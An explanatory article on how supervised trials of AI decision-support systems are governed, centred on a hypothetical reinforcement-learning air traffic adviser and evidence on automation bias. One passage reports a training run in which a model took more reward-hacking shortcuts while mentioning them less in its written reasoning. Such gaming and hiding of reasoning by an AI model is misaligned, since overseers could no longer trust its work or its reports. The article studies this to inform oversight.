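# How trials of AI decision-support systems are governed: entry and exit criteria, escalation, incident response and review

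## What a supervised trial of an AI adviser is, and what surrounds it

An AI decision-support system recommends an action to a person, such as a doctor, an official or an air traffic controller, who has the authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Before making such a system part of ordinary work, an organisation often tries it under supervision on real cases, in a limited setting and for a limited time. The trial's governance wrapper is the set of roles, rules, records and powers that settle when the trial may begin, who watches it, what they write down and who can stop it. This wrapper is separate from the AI system and its technical safeguards.

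The TEA Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes such a trial in detail. It is a case study in the assurance training material of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. An AI agent follows live traffic in one sector of the London Area Control Centre's airspace, at the heights where aircraft cruise. When two aircraft look likely to come too close, the agent recommends a clearance, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. A controller issues the clearance, alters it or ignores it. Only the controller speaks to the pilots, and the controller is responsible for every instruction they receive.

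The trial is hypothetical. TEA Platform calls it "a plausible near-future scenario", and the agent exists only in simulation. The agent comes from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on one or two simulated Boeing 757s in an invented sector, with separate versions for turning and for changing altitude. The scenario also supposes that the agent has passed an assessment adapted from the course for trainee controllers. This is also hypothetical, because the assessment in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) was of two other agents that work on different principles.

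### How the agent reaches a recommendation

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Every six seconds, the interval between UK radar updates, it receives a "state", a short list of numbers that describes the traffic. Carvell and colleagues used ten numbers for two aircraft on course to meet. Four for each aircraft give the turns needed to face each of the next two waypoints, the distance from the middle of the route and the time since the last instruction. The other two are the direction and distance from one aircraft to the other.

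A "policy", here a neural network with two layers of 64 artificial neurons, uses the state to choose among five actions: turn either aircraft ten degrees left or right, or do nothing. Software then enters the new heading and runs the network again before any time passes. If the network chooses the same right turn seven times, the software merges the turns into one instruction to turn right 70 degrees. The policy stays fixed during the imagined trial, so the agent does not learn from having its advice rejected, although its next reading of the traffic reflects what the controller did.

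The network was trained to collect as much reward as possible, so a controller who asks why the agent proposes that turn has no written rule to look up. The reward was a weighted sum. In the version that keeps two aircraft apart, Carvell and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to staying on the route, 0.3 to issuing few instructions and 2.0 to separation, with bonuses at the end of each run. Their formulas produce some odd penalties. The agent loses about 0.63 points per time step when an aircraft is 6 nautical miles off its route, but only about 0.37 when two aircraft are 75 miles apart on paths that will bring them to exactly the 5-mile minimum. The second penalty grows as the aircraft close on each other, and the agent maximises the total over a whole run, so the comparison doesn't establish how it will behave. It does illustrate TEA Platform's point that the cause of a needlessly sharp turn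 may lie in the weighting and not in the traffic at that moment.

The people around a trial also want different explanations. A controller has seconds, and wants to know why the advice concerns this aircraft and why it comes now. A developer tracing a fault wants the network's internal values, and a regulator wants evidence that ties the agent's behaviour to established standards of competence. A researcher who interviewed controllers for Project Bluebird reported in Stuff in August 2026 that they worried about AI agents as "black boxes". One controller recalled that automatic conflict alerts made everyone nervous when they were introduced, until people learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. That kind of trust comes more from experience than from explanation, and a trial is one place to gain that experience.

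### Assurance cases and the origin of the wrapper

The scenario is an exercise in building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Assurance cases have long been used in aviation and energy, usually to show that a system is safe. According to the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, researchers at the Turing Institute and the University of York built the platform to extend the method to goals such as fairness and explainability.

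The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* describes the parts of such a case. The 'goal claim' states what the case must show, for example that a system's outputs are explainable to its users. This is too vague to test, so the case also needs more specific 'property claims', such as that the screen shows a simple estimate of uncertainty beside each output. Evidence supports the property claims, for example results from workshops in which users tried to interpret those estimates. The 'strategy' is the reasoning that breaks the goal into properties. A statement of context sets the limits of the case, because a tool for hospital staff needs different claims from a phone app for patients. *Annexe 5*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, adds that if the argument rests on a step in the system's development, the evidence has to show that the step happened. Likewise,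 a written rule for halting a trial is weaker evidence than a record of somebody using it.

In the air traffic scenario the goal is that the agent's behaviour be explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to correct it and regulators to evaluate it. TEA Platform suggests four strategies for arguing this:

1. Break the reward into its components and show how the balance among them shaped what the agent learned to put first.
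2. Show that explanations help the controller keep track of the traffic and do not compete with that task for attention.
3. Map in advance the conditions in which the agent performs well, then monitor for signs that it has left them, with closer supervision or a return to manual control if it has.
4. Show that the trial has clear roles, entry and exit criteria, escalation paths, incident response procedures and periodic review.

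The fourth strategy depends least on anyone understanding the network. It relies on an "organisational and procedural wrapper" around the trial to ensure that people detect problems, investigate them and act, "even where individual explanations are imperfect". (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues also use "wrapper" in an unrelated sense, for the software that merges small turns into large ones.) The suggested evidence is documentation, structured reviews, and monitoring of how often and when controllers override the agent, that is, reject or change a recommendation.

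Claims about how people run a project are normal in an assurance case. The Alan Turing Institute's *An Introduction to Argument-Based Assurance* lists project governance alongside design among the things a case may cover. This strategy is unusual because it has to make up for gaps in the other three, and whether it can is open to dispute. TEA Platform also gives only an outline of it, sets no thresholds or review dates, and leaves as a discussion question who has the authority to halt the trial and on what basis.

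### From laboratory to routine use

Not all software that helps controllers counts as decision support. The most advanced tools UK controllers use today predict flight paths, flag possible conflicts and let a controller test an instruction before giving it, but they never recommend one. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for anything from a tool that proposes solutions to a system with some control of its own. A system that can act without a person's agreement is no longer decision support, and a trial of it would need different safeguards.

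A laboratory test involves no live operation. Project Bluebird's laboratory is a digital twin, a simulation of London's airspace that draws on records of more than 20 million flights and can run up to 200 times faster than real time. Karp and Iannotta, in *Aerospace America*, describe a test in which an agent directed recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. A mistake in such a test affects no real flights, and the team can run the same traffic again.

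A shadow trial uses live data, but the system's output has no effect on what anyone does. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026. Flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, the agent would instruct only digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. This comparison is difficult because a digital aircraft diverges from the real one once it follows the agent's instructions. The simulation must then predict how the real aircraft would have flown, and errors in that prediction make the comparison less reliable. A shadow trial also can't show how controllers respond to advice, because they receive none.

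In a supervised trial, the advice reaches someone who can act on it. The trial therefore tests the system and its supervisor together, and they can fail in ways that neither would alone. The controller may rely on the agent too much, or dismiss its advice unread. Operation Blue Skies, in the oceanic airspace that NATS manages over the eastern North Atlantic, is a real example with lower stakes than the Turing Institute's scenario. AI models forecast where aircraft will leave persistent, warming vapour trails, and the forecasts are used to recommend changes of height, typically about 2,000 feet according to International Airport Review. Controllers handle the changes through their usual channels and procedures. According to the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which helps to run the funding programme, the trial is limited to two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28, with some 20 to 40 test days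 in each, at times of lighter traffic. NATS assesses the safety of the trial and trains the controllers, while Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge evaluate the results. The AI advises on climate and has no part in keeping aircraft apart, so the trial offers little guidance on how to supervise an agent that does.

Routine use can also begin gradually, which makes it easy to confuse with a trial. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an $875 million effort to manage airspace with AI, as Rose reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). FLYING reported that the agency's planning tool, SMART, predicts traffic and weather so that planners can head off congestion, while human controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. The agency planned to start in Washington, DC, and extend the tool across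 the country over one to two years, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*. This is a rollout, because the agency has already decided to use the tool and only has to settle how fast. In a trial, nobody has yet decided whether to use the system, and somebody should have written down beforehand which results would count against it.

### Who sees what, and who may decide

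The controller sees the live traffic, each recommendation and any explanation that comes with it, and may accept, change or reject any recommendation without asking anyone. Nobody in the trial formally has greater power, but the controller has to use it within seconds, and TEA Platform cites decades of research showing that people who only monitor automation gradually lose their understanding of the situation. Each controller also sees only one shift at a time, so a fault that appears once in several hundred recommendations may look like a single odd suggestion to everyone who encounters it.

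A dedicated safety officer monitors the trial using a real-time record of every recommendation and response. The officer's powers are not stated in the scenario. A real trial would need a rule on whether the officer can switch the agent off mid-session or must ask someone else to do it.

The engineering team has the closest view of the network's estimates of future reward, how evenly it weighted the possible actions, and how its choices change when someone alters an input. The team can diagnose a fault and propose a remedy, but it should not be able to repair the agent during the trial without disclosing it, because results from before and after the change would describe two different systems. The fixed policy and version record guard against this.

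NATS, as the air navigation provider, runs the control room and holds the operational data. It has to approve the trial under its own safety management system before the proposal reaches the regulator. It would also use the trial's results to support any case it makes for wider deployment, so although it has reason to look for faults, it also has reason to hope there are few.

The trial oversight board sets the entry criteria, which specify what must be shown before the trial starts, and the exit criteria, which specify when it stops, pauses, expands or finishes. The board monitors the safety thresholds and decides whether to continue, modify or halt the trial. To do that, it needs the override records and the design history, including why the engineers weighted the reward as they did and which traffic the training covered. TEA Platform concedes that the board would have no precedent to work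 from. Because boards meet only at intervals and aircraft can converge within minutes, someone on shift also needs the power to suspend the agent first and explain afterwards.

Observers from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, see the same documentation and evaluate the trial independently, but do not run it. The CAA has no established route for certifying a reinforcement-learning agent in this role, and its observers would be gathering evidence for rules that do not yet exist. Pilots and passengers bear most of the physical risk but have no part in these decisions, and the pilots may not know that an agent is involved.

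Each part of the wrapper answers a question that the agent's own explanations leave open.

| Part of the wrapper | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Who may accept advice, suspend the agent or end the trial? |
| Entry criteria | What must be shown before the trial, or its next stage, begins? |
| Exit criteria | What would make the trial stop, pause, expand or finish? |
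| Records and override monitoring | What did the agent recommend, and what did the person do? |
| Escalation path | How does a concern reach someone who can act on it? |
| Incident response | What happens after harm, or after a near miss? |
| Periodic review | Does the evidence so far justify going on? |

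## Can procedure make up for imperfect explanations?

The claim that a good wrapper can compensate for poor explanations packs several claims into one. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Explanations of single recommendations are incomplete, or unfaithful to what drove the recommendation.
2. Faults still leave traces in outcomes, in disagreements between the system and its supervisors, or in records.
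3. Someone is in a position to notice those traces.
4. The finding reaches a person with authority.
5. That person acts in time.
6. Exposure is small enough that any harm done before then is tolerable.

Hence a trial can be acceptably safe without full explanations.

Premise 1 is a statement of the problem, and the conclusion depends on the other five. For the wrapper to catch a given fault, premises 2 to 5 must all hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the wrapper would catch 0.9⁴ of all faults, or about 66%. In practice the premises probably fail together, because a controller who has come to trust the agent will both notice less and report less. That would raise the share of faults caught, to 90% at most, but the wrapper would then repeatedly miss the same sort of fault.

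### Whether explanations match what drives the system

An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the output. Most of the recent evidence on this concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because many write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint towards one answer to a question, then check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason mentioned relying on the hint in less than 20% of such cases, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

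*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, although a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that answers depend more on the written steps when the problem is hard or when developers have tuned the model for reasoning. This is a problem for trials because easy, routine recommendations may make up most of what a supervisor reviews, and their stated reasons are the least likely to have influenced the recommendation. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out a key factor.

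Training can also make a model's stated reasons a less reliable guide to its behaviour, and Google documented an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of "reward hacking" (earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words about hacking fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training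 process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. A trial team that penalises an adviser for alarming explanations may therefore stop the explanations without changing the behaviour.

The air traffic agent writes no reasoning, so these percentages don't apply to it. Its explanations would come from tools that engineers apply to the network from outside, and TEA Platform lists several candidates. One uses the agent's "value function", a second network that estimates future reward. A sudden drop in the estimate could warn the controller that a situation is getting worse, but a low estimate means only that the agent expects less reward, and nobody has yet established how that relates to a safety margin. Another candidate is a contrastive explanation, such as "the agent turned aircraft A left because B was closing from the right, and would not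 have turned A if B had been five nautical miles further away". This explanation can be faithful but incomplete, because it identifies the input that mattered without showing whether the agent gives it the right weight. Premise 1 therefore holds for both kinds of system, though for different reasons.

### A fault that looks normal

TEA Platform raises the hardest case for premise 2 as a discussion question. If the reward gives too little weight to a rare but critical hazard, the agent's advice will be consistently wrong, and explanation tools alone are unlikely to reveal the error. An example with invented numbers shows why.

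Suppose the hazard is a pilot who misses the first call and starts a turn late, which happens in one of every 1,000 encounters between converging aircraft. The agent can recommend a tight turn, which leaves enough room if the pilot responds promptly, or a wide turn, which leaves enough room even if the pilot responds late. The wide turn takes the aircraft further off its route, which reduces the reward by 0.5 points. The engineers set the penalty for letting two aircraft come too close at 100 points. The expected penalty for the tight turn is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 points, which is less than 0.5, so the agent learns to recommend the tight turn. It would learn to recommend the wide turn only if the penalty exceeded 500 points. If the simulator never included a late pilot, no penalty would be large enough, because the agent would never incur it.

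The agent now gives bad advice in every encounter of this type, and 999 times out of 1,000 nothing happens. Its route-keeping figures look better than a more cautious agent's would. The value estimate stays high because the second network learned from the same rewards. The agent is not uncertain between actions and the traffic is familiar, so neither the uncertainty monitor nor the detector for unfamiliar traffic raises an alert. A contrastive explanation correctly identifies the converging aircraft as the reason for the turn. All of these tools work as designed, but they miss the fault because they measure the agent against the priorities it learned, and those priorities are wrong.

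The remaining signs are faint. With 20 such encounters a day, a pilot replies late about once in 50 days, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that an eight-week trial will include no late replies. Disagreements may appear sooner, as controllers who have dealt with late replies may widen the turn a little each time. Several hundred changes in the same direction are evidence, even though each one looks like personal taste.

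That depends on the controllers allowing for a hazard that the agent ignores, but people and machines can miss the same hazard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations. In some, a diagnostic assistant ran in the background, hidden from the doctor. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in an estimated 38.8% of cases, leaving no disagreement to record.

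The design history would also contain a trace of the fault, because it records the 100-point penalty and perhaps the reason for choosing it. But the penalty looks harmless until somebody considers what it implies for pilots who respond late. TEA Platform recommends looking for such faults with probe scenarios, tests at the edge of the agent's competence, and comparisons with agents that follow written rules. If the engineers made one simulated pilot in ten respond late, the fault would probably appear within a few dozen runs. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for hazards that somebody has thought to test, but much less safe for others.

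### Supervisors and wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested something close to Premise 3, a claim about people, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a large early experiment in *JAMA* on whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw an image-based explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With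 explanations, the loss was still 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did reveal the problem, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Teaching people to be critical of AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,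 against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the faulty three was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Another experiment resembles a trial in which the system performs well at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A system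 that was wrong 12 times in 40 should never get into a supervised trial, so these figures don't predict how often supervisors in such a trial would miss errors. But rarer errors may not be easier to catch, since a supervisor who rarely sees them gets little practice at catching them.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports the most troubling result for procedural safeguards, because its doctors saw the outcomes of their decisions and still did not learn from them. In the first experiment, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI label marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. After every decision, the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered.

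The doctors gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 55.7% of the others. At those rates, a doctor would on average see about 19 of the first 30 patients recover and about 14 of the second 30, so acting on the false label produced results that seemed to confirm it. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and they failed to realise it. A trial could mislead its overseers in the same way if its only outcome data come from cases that the advice has influenced. It needs some comparable cases in which people decide without the advice.

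An override rate is hard to interpret unless someone also establishes whether the overrides were correct, so these findings don't mean that supervisors should override more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw an AI recommendation. They corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected the recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that in 16% of cases, examiners reached a wrong diagnosis because they disregarded a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that matched the AI's suggestion.

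There is also evidence that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those with no AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. That restriction also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

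Cases where the advice was wrong better show whether a supervisor can catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare version. The reasoning therefore made them more accurate overall but not noticeably better at rejecting this kind of error. They did much worse with a third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following its wrong first choice 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong.

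Procedure can partly make up for imperfect explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They could see which recommendations to check more closely without anyone having to understand why ChatGPT had gone wrong.

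Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. This approach suits a radiologist better than an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging. Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, since people defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

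So the supervising controller can't be the only person in a position to notice wrong advice. Someone who is not working the traffic has to compare the advice with the outcomes. The trial team should also measure how often its own controllers catch wrong advice, for example by planting some in simulator sessions.

### From a concern to a halt

These experiments end with the doctor's decision, so they don't show whether a doctor who spotted bad advice would have told anyone. In a control room, a bad recommendation that the controller corrects does no harm and may never be reported. Poor explanations make premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the controller can report only that a turn felt tight. If a board hears this from three controllers while the engineers present excellent separation figures, it may well dismiss the concern as personal preference. Controllers must therefore be able to escalate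 a concern without identifying its cause, and clusters of similar amendments must be passed on even if nobody can explain them.

Premise 5 sets different deadlines for different faults. Converging aircraft leave minutes to respond, while a misweighted reward may leave weeks. TEA Platform suggests "circuit breakers", automatic protections that take effect when a measure such as the override rate crosses a threshold. These act faster than any board, but only on faults that change the measure. Without an explanation, the person deciding also can't tell a narrow fault from a broad one. The cautious response is to suspend the whole agent. Because that is costly and disruptive, people have a reason to wait for more evidence.

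Premise 6 can be written as a product. The expected harm before a halt is roughly

N × f × a × h × T

where N is the number of recommendations per day, f the share that are faulty, a the share of faulty ones that the supervisor accepts, h the average harm from each one accepted, and T the number of days until someone suspends the system. Suppose the agent makes 200 recommendations a day, one in 1,000 is faulty and the controller accepts half of those. One faulty clearance then gets through every ten days. If a safety officer suspends the agent after a week, the expected number is 0.7. If the matter waits 90 days for a quarterly board meeting, it is nine.

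The wrapper's main attraction is that no term in the formula measures how well anyone understands the network. An organisation can reduce N by limiting the trial to quiet hours, or T by giving someone on shift the power to suspend the agent. A shadow trial sets a to zero. But f and h are unknown at the start, and a hidden fault leads people to underestimate them. An average can also hide the worst case. A bad forecast of vapour trails in Operation Blue Skies may waste some fuel or miss a climate benefit, whereas an error in keeping aircraft apart could kill hundreds of people. When an error could be that serious, a small N is not enough, and some independent protection, such as the existing conflict alerts, has to prevent an accepted error from causing a collision.

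### The case against unexplained advice, and the reply from medicine

Some people reject the whole argument, holding that a system nobody can explain should not advise on safety-critical decisions at all, however good its record. TEA Platform asks its readers whether an agent should count as safe if it performs consistently well but its developers cannot fully explain its recommendations, and does not offer an answer.

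There are good reasons for the objection. A controller who can't tell why the agent proposes a turn has formal authority to refuse it but few grounds for doing so, and the experiments on doctors suggest that such authority often goes unused. A good record also covers only the conditions the agent has worked in, whereas an engineer who knows how a system works can often predict what it will do in untested conditions. There may also be alternatives to an opaque agent. Project Bluebird has already put a rules-based agent and an optimisation-based agent through its version of the trainee controllers' assessment. If either performs nearly as well, it is hard to see why passengers should bear the extra risk of an opaque one.

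People who think procedure can make up for imperfect explanations usually cite medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it works until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Drug regulators want controlled trials in which the benefits outweigh the harms, but they do not insist on a full account of why a drug works. If this standard is good enough for drugs, they argue, it should be good enough for advice that a trained professional can refuse.

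The comparison with drugs is fair only up to a point, because software changes. Aspirin contains the same molecule every year, but a single update to an AI adviser can make the earlier evidence about it obsolete. A trial can freeze the version, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their diagnostic assistant, but in routine use somebody will eventually want to update the software.

An AI system's faults also spread differently from a drug's. A bad reaction to a drug often depends on the patient, so harm tends to appear as scattered cases among many people who do well. But the agent with the misweighted reward would recommend the same tight turn in every similar encounter, in every control room that used it. The checks may also share the fault. A traffic light derived from three language models helps little if all three learned the same mistake from similar text.

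Traffic patterns and data quality also change faster than human biology. The air traffic agent learned from clean, complete simulated data. Live radar and flight plans can arrive late or with gaps, and TEA Platform warns that this may not be obvious to either the agent or the controller.

Even drug trials miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The argument from medicine therefore counters the claim that explanation is always necessary, but it supports only the use of one fixed version of a system, in conditions like those of the trial, with continued monitoring and a new review of the evidence after each change.

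### What explanations add after a fault

Suppose a pilot responds late, and two aircraft pass four miles apart when the minimum is five. The records show the traffic, the recommended turn, the version of the policy and the controller's acceptance, but not why the agent recommended a tight turn. It may have received an out-of-date radar position, met a kind of traffic missing from its training, or done exactly what it was rewarded for in training. The remedy depends on the cause. A radar fault may affect only one afternoon's advice and call for a repair to the data feed, whereas a fault in the reward casts doubt on every tight turn recommended since the trial began and means retraining the agent.

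Explanation tools are much better suited to incident review than to the control room, because the analysis can take days and controllers never need to read the results. The policy is fixed, so engineers can rerun it on the recorded traffic as often as they like, changing one thing at a time. If the agent recommends the same turn with corrected radar data, stale data was not the cause. Integrated gradients, a method that attributes an output to its inputs, can show which aircraft's position influenced the turn most. Analysis of the reward's components can then show how much distance between aircraft the agent gives up for a straighter route.

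If the adviser were a language model, investigators could ask it why it gave the bad advice, but the evidence on hints suggests that they should treat the answer only as a lead. The better test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the advice changes.

The explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did little to help clinicians diagnose patients, but an engineer who saw low bone density highlighted in a case of suspected pneumonia would have a good idea of what to fix. Procedure is enough to suspend the agent on the day of the near miss, but knowing the cause matters when the board decides whether to restart it. If nobody has found out why the near miss happened, the engineers don't know which situations to test a retrained agent in, and the board would have to wait for another late pilot to learn whether the fault has gone.

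## What must be shown before a trial starts

Entry criteria are what a team must show before a trial, or a stage of one, may begin. They should be in writing well before the planned start date, because by that date the organisation has trained staff, spent money and perhaps told the press, and people in that position are inclined to treat a narrowly missed criterion as met.

A team that wants to try out an AI adviser has five kinds of thing to show:

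- The system is competent, meaning that it does the task well enough in tests that resemble the real work.
- The test environment is faithful, so that competence in the simulator is evidence of competence outside it.
- The supervising staff are ready. They know where the system is weak, can catch bad advice and can work without it.
- The live data are good enough, which means as complete and up to date as the system needs.
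- The governance is ready, with a named person holding each power, a halt that staff have rehearsed, and logs that work.

A failure in one of these can undermine the others. Passing a test in an unrealistic simulator is weak evidence of competence, and a competent agent will still give bad advice if its radar positions are half a minute old.

### An examination for AI agents

Project Bluebird tests competence with Machine Basic Training, which Carvell and colleagues adapted from the five-month course that NATS gives all new trainee controllers. UK regulations set the course's objectives. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, and instructors grade them on six competencies. The machine version keeps four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Coordination means making and keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and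 at what height each aircraft crosses the boundary. The machine version leaves out communication and "human factors", such as resilience after a mistake.

An agent can practise on the training exercises as often as its developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. In the exam, the agent directs traffic in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each run and writes a report grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. To pass, the agent must be satisfactory in all of them, and no fixed number of marks guarantees this. The assessor can forgive a small, isolated error, but a recurring flaw may well fail the agent.

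Two agents have taken the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree whose rules come from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans to find the most efficient set that meets its safety constraints.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
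| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit height. Hawk missed exit heights three times in January, once by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers then changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height.

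In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explained one of the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon, who didn't name the agent, attributed the failure to processing power and considered the underlying design sound. That may be right, but a control room also runs in real time, so an entry criterion has to apply to the version that can keep up. Cannon also said that passing or failing wasn't the aim of the exercise. The team was using the exam to improve its agents, not to decide whether to admit them to a trial.

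The Turing Institute's hypothetical trial does use it for admission, but neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learning agent like the one in that scenario, and neither passed. Hawk's progress between January and August is also a poor guide to how quickly a learning agent would improve. When an assessor criticised Hawk's planning, its developers could find the relevant rules and rewrite them. A neural network has no such rules, so its developers would have to change the reward or the training traffic, retrain it, and check that it hadn't got worse at something else.

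Even a full pass would leave many questions unanswered. The course is an early stage in a controller's training, and trainees who complete it have further stages to finish before getting a licence. The agent also directs the traffic itself in the exam, whereas an adviser has to give its recommendation to a busy person in time and in a usable form, which Machine Basic Training doesn't cover.

### Why safety failed when no aircraft came too close

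In Medway, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Both agents met this requirement but failed on safety, because the course teaches controllers to *ensure* separation as well as maintain it. An instruction ensures separation if the aircraft will stay far enough apart without further instructions.

Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height at which another is crossing its path. A controller could clear it all the way up, expecting it to get through in time, and step in if it climbs too slowly. But if the radio is busy when the controller needs to step in, the two may come too close. The safer method is to clear the first aircraft to 1,000 feet below the second, wait until they have passed, then clear it to continue. Both methods usually produce the same result on the radar screen, but only the second is safe if something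 goes wrong.

Carvell and colleagues report that Falcon did not lose separation in any exercise but failed to ensure it in several scenarios. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

Counting collisions or close passes would not have revealed any of this. If losses of separation happen at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in three half-hour exercises is e^(−1.5r), which falls to 5% when r is about two per hour. So if an agent has no losses of separation in one sitting of the exam, the assessor still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it loses separation almost twice an hour, which would be appalling. The assessor learns much more from the same 90 minutes by looking at how the agent kept the aircraft apart.

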